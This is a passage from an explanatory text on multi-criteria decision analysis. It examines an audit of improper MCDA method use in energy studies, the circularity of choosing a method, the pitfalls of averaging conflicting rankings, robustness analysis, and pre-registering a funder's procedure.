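Cinelli, Burgherr and colleagues (2022), in *Proper and improper uses of MCDA methods in energy systems analysis*, used the software to check 56 published applications. They judged the method proper in 21 cases and improper in 33 (59%), with 41 faults among the 33. In the other two, the mismatch between the software and the published choice came from errors in the software's database, which the team corrected.

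| Fault | Cases |
|---|---|
| Weights from AHP or its extension ANP used in another method | 14 |
| Verbal ratings coded as numbers and treated as measurements | 8 |
| AHP applied to scores whose ratios have no meaning | 5 |
| Ranking method used for a sorting problem | 5 |
| Method with meaningful scores used when only the order mattered | 5 |
| Importance weights used as exchange rates | 2 |
| Scores normalised for a method that doesn't need it | 1 |
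| Possible interaction between criteria ignored | 1 |

Some of these faults can easily change a result. One study used VIKOR to rank four designs for solar water heating in Belgrade, and some of the scores were verbal ratings. Such ratings give only an order, so the analyst has to make up numbers for them. Suppose one design is "medium" on two equally weighted criteria and another is "low" on one and "high" on the other. Coding the ratings as 1, 2 and 3 gives both designs a total of 4, but coding them as 2, 4 and 7 makes the second design win by 9 to 8.

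Other faults are nearly harmless. A study of manufacturing processes used WASPAS, a scoring method, but discussed only the resulting order. Cinelli and colleagues correctly say that a method without meaningful scores would have been enough, but ignoring the scores doesn't make the ranking wrong. In the study that used ELECTRE II, normalising the data first was unnecessary. A linear rescaling leaves the order on each criterion unchanged, so it affects the result only if the analyst forgets to convert the discordance limits.

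In the case with the ignored interaction, every option had the same blackout costs. The software treats this as a sign that the criterion must interact with others, and recommends a version of ELECTRE III that can handle interactions. Deleting the criterion would be simpler, and the article says such a criterion should be removed if it doesn't interact with others.

The largest category is also the most debatable. Cinelli and colleagues hold that AHP weights express ratios of importance and are meaningful only inside AHP. The concern is justified when people compare criteria without knowing the ranges of the scores. But an analyst could instead ask people to make pairwise comparisons of the swings from the worst score to the best on each criterion, and the resulting weights would suit a min-max weighted sum. This would still be improper under their rule as stated.

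The 59% therefore depends heavily on the paper's taxonomy. A reader who doesn't object to AHP weights in other methods or to unused scores would drop 19 of the 41 faults. That would leave 14 to 22 improper cases (25% to 39%), depending on how the faults overlap.

The team also had to interpret the published studies, and about 11% of the entries describing the 56 cases were its own deductions or assumptions. Two of the six guidelines behind the verdicts each came from a single case in the sample. The sample wasn't random, since the team chose 14 cases because they used less common methods. Cinelli and colleagues didn't recalculate any results with the recommended methods, so nobody knows how many of the 33 decisions would have changed.

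The software's recommended remedy is also sometimes odd. One study had people divide points among the criteria and then used the resulting weights in a value function. The software recommends switching to QUALIFLEX, a pairwise method that meets 18 of the 21 requirements, because it accepts weights of that kind. An analyst who can still reach the decision-maker could keep the value function and ask for swing weights instead. Changing the method to fit badly chosen questions means that the choice of questions determines how much compensation the analysis allows.

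*A Rapid Literature Review of Multi-Criteria Decision Support Methods* (Zhao, Smith and colleagues, 2022) covers 54 studies that set priorities among health threats or interventions. Forty used a weighted average or similar value-based method and nine used outranking. In most of the studies, the reviewers could not work out why the researchers had chosen one type over the other, so readers can't check whether the choice was a good one. Zhao and colleagues recommend involving a specialist in the methods while the team is still defining the problem.

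Wątróbski and colleagues say that people usually choose a method because they know it or have software for it, and then adjust the problem to fit. Yet the researchers tested their own selection rules by checking whether the recommended methods matched those experts had used in transport and logistics studies. If published choices are as unreliable as the energy study suggests, matching them is weak evidence that the rules are right.

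### Does choosing a method require a method?

An analyst looking for the best method might score the candidates on ease of use, available software and protection against choosing an option with a serious weakness, which produces another performance table. If three methods happened to get the same scores and weights as the three projects, the weighted sum would recommend method A and TOPSIS would recommend method B. The analyst would then have to choose between the weighted sum and TOPSIS before choosing a method. Triantaphyllou and Mann named this the decision-making paradox in their 1989 comparison of four methods. Cinelli and colleagues report that Guitouni and Martel called it a vicious circle.

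Some tools for choosing a multi-criteria method use such a method to make the choice. Of the 23 tools that Cinelli and colleagues reviewed in 2020, four score each method's suitability with formulas such as weighted averages or compromise programming. Another uses a neural network to avoid this circularity. It picked the right method in 64% to 73% of tests, but it doesn't explain its recommendation when the user's problem has no perfect match.

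The other 18 tools use rules. For example, an analyst who needs a complete ranking can exclude every method that doesn't produce one, without weighing this requirement against any other. Strictly speaking, applying such rules is itself a multi-criteria method, because it sets a minimum standard on every criterion. But it needs no weights, common scale or exchange rates between criteria, so there is much less to dispute.

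Filtering methods by requirements settles the choice only when exactly one method passes. If eight pass, as they do for the funder, the analyst needs another way to choose among them. If none passes, someone has to decide which requirement to give up. In that case, MCDA-MSS reports how many requirements each method meets, such as 22 out of 24. Ranking methods by that count amounts to a weighted sum with equal weights, unless the user has marked some requirements as essential. So when several methods pass or none does, the analyst again needs a multi-criteria method to choose a multi-criteria method.

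The paradox is less serious for a funder than for a researcher who wants to name the best method in general, because the funder only needs a method whose assumptions it accepts for this decision. Whether a score of 100 should make up for a score of 10 depends on what the funder values, so the funder can decide this without first ranking the methods.

### Reporting and averaging conflicting rankings

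When several suitable methods disagree, the analyst can publish all the rankings. That is enough if they share a winner. If they don't, the reader needs to know what each ranking assumes. For example, "A wins if strengths fully offset weaknesses, and B wins if they don't" is more useful to a funder than a table of rankings labelled only with method names.

Many analysts prefer a single answer. They can average each option's ranks across the methods, take its most common rank, or give more weight to methods that correlate well with the others. Averaging makes sense when the differences are random errors, as they might be between reviewers of the same proposal, but differences between methods are often systematic because each method represents a different view of what the decision-maker wants.

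Compromise programming on a fixed scale shows the problem with averaging rankings, since only the exponent changes. With full compensation (an exponent of 1) the order is A, B, C, and with none (an infinite exponent) it is B, C, A. The average positions are 1.5 for B, 2 for A and 2.5 for C, so B looks like a consensus even though nobody has agreed on it. A funder who accepts full compensation should choose A, but the average puts B first and hides the fact that the ranking depends on compensation.

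The result also depends on which methods the analyst includes. SPOTIS and PROMETHEE II can both be set up to be equivalent to the weighted sum, and they then rank the projects A, B, C. Adding them in that form changes the average ranks to 1.5 for A and 1.75 for B, so A becomes the consensus because the analyst has counted one rule three times under different names.

Weighting the methods by their correlations makes this worse. Each of the three identical rankings has an average correlation of 0.5 with the others, while the ranking from the method that doesn't allow compensation has −0.5. That method would get zero or even negative weight, although it may be the only one that represents the funder's view.

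Averaging each project's rank across methods is a Borda count with the methods as voters. A late application can therefore change the combined order of two existing projects, even if no method changes its own order of those two.

### Exploring all the preferences that fit

An analyst can also keep one rule, instead of combining methods, and vary what the decision-maker hasn't settled. Cinelli and colleagues distinguish two ways to do this. In a sensitivity analysis, the analyst starts with a recommendation and tests whether different assumptions would change it. In a robustness analysis, the analyst includes the uncertainty from the start and looks for conclusions that hold for all or most of the plausible values.

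The next table shows results from the weighted sum of the raw scores, using every set of weights that fits what the funder has said. The percentages treat all those sets as equally likely.

| What the funder has said | A first | B first | C first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing about the weights | 44% | 46% | 9% |
| A point on criterion 1 is worth at least as much as a point on either of the others | 87% | 13% | never |
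| The same, and a point on criterion 2 is worth at least as much as one on criterion 3 | 99.7% | 0.3% | never |

One modest statement about the weights eliminates C, because A then beats it under every remaining set of weights. That conclusion is stronger than the percentages, which depend on assuming that all sets are equally likely. Cinelli and colleagues point out that analysts usually make this assumption without saying so.

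The table still covers only the weighted sum. If the weights are fixed at 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3 but the value curves can vary, any of the three projects can come first. Even when A wins with 99.7% of the possible weights, it can lose to B if the funder cares much more about the first points on a criterion than the last. A robustness analysis covers only the uncertainty the analyst includes. In the health review, 37 of the 54 studies tested their results for uncertainty, most often by varying the weights (21 studies) or the scores (12). Neither test shows whether a different view of compensation would change the priorities.

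The analyst can also explore the curves by asking the funder to compare a few past or invented projects and keeping every value function that agrees with the answers. A preference is called necessary if all the remaining functions support it and possible if at least one does. Cinelli and colleagues note that people find it easier to make choices than to explain them, which is one reason such indirect questions have become popular.

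### Asking about the trade-off that divides the methods

A well-chosen comparison can resolve the disagreement without any calculation. The methods rank A and B differently because A has two high scores and one very low one. The analyst could therefore invent two projects, one scoring 60 on every criterion and the other scoring 100, 90 and 20, and ask which the funder would support.

If the funder prefers the balanced project to the uneven one, B should get the grant, because B scores higher than the balanced project on every criterion and neither A nor C scores higher than the uneven project on any. This holds for any weights and value curves, as long as the funder's preferences respect dominance and are transitive.

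If the funder prefers the uneven project, the choice between A and B remains open, because that project is better than A. The analyst can then offer a choice between a project scoring 95, 75 and 5 and one scoring 70 on every criterion. A funder who still chooses the uneven project must prefer A to B, since A is better than this second uneven project and B is worse than the balanced one.

Some funders will choose the uneven project in the first comparison and the balanced one in the second. Their preferences lie between the two, and the analyst can narrow the range with further questions. If the funders can't answer those, the decision is close for them, and using another method would only hide this. They might do better to ask the applicants for more information about criterion 3.

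Cinelli and colleagues mention a similar test, which is to show the decision-maker a few pairs of options and check whether the answers fit the method's assumptions. Answers can depend on the wording or order of the questions, which is a reason to ask about more than one pair. If committee members answer differently, the chair can see what they disagree about, which an average of their rankings doesn't show.

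### Picking a method for its result

An official who already favours one of the three projects can find a respectable method to support it. The weighted sum of the raw scores selects A, TOPSIS selects B, and PROMETHEE II with the usual preference function selects C. Each method has a long literature, and a report that shows only one will look objective.

An analyst can influence the result through the choice of method without intending to deceive. They may try one method, suspect a mistake because the winner is surprising, and switch methods until the result looks reasonable. If five alternative methods each had an independent 15% chance of changing the winner, at least one would change it 56% of the time. Real methods overlap, so the true figure would be lower, but trying several and reporting one still gives the analyst some control over the result. When a study doesn't explain its choice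 of method, readers can't tell whether this happened.

The best safeguard is to fix the procedure before anyone sees the scores. Naming the method is not enough, because TOPSIS can change its winner with the normalisation and PROMETHEE II with the preference function. The funder should write down:

- the criteria, which direction is better on each, and the lowest and highest possible scores
- the questions that will produce the weights, and who will answer them
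- the aggregation rule, with every threshold and exponent
- what happens if two projects are nearly tied, or if one arrives late or withdraws

Fixed scales make this easier because the funder can set swing weights for the range from 0 to 100 before any applications arrive. Testing the procedure on invented projects also helps. If a project with scores of 100, 80 and 10 wins the trial, the funder can object to the rule before it affects any real applicants.

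MCDA-MSS can supply part of the record, because the user's answers document why a method was shortlisted. But someone who wants a particular method could choose answers that lead to it. The record is a safeguard only if it is dated before the scores are known. Preferably, it is also kept by someone with no interest in the outcome.

Fixing a method in advance stops a funder from picking whichever one gives the result it wants, but the fixed method may still be a bad one. The funder should correct a mistake, such as treating a cost as a benefit, whenever someone finds it. It is harder to know what to do when the calculation is correct but the funder dislikes the winner. The funder may have discovered a real preference that the rule left out, such as a minimum standard on criterion 3, or may just have wanted another applicant to win. In either case the funder should publish the original ranking,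 explain the departure from it and apply any new rule to all the projects.
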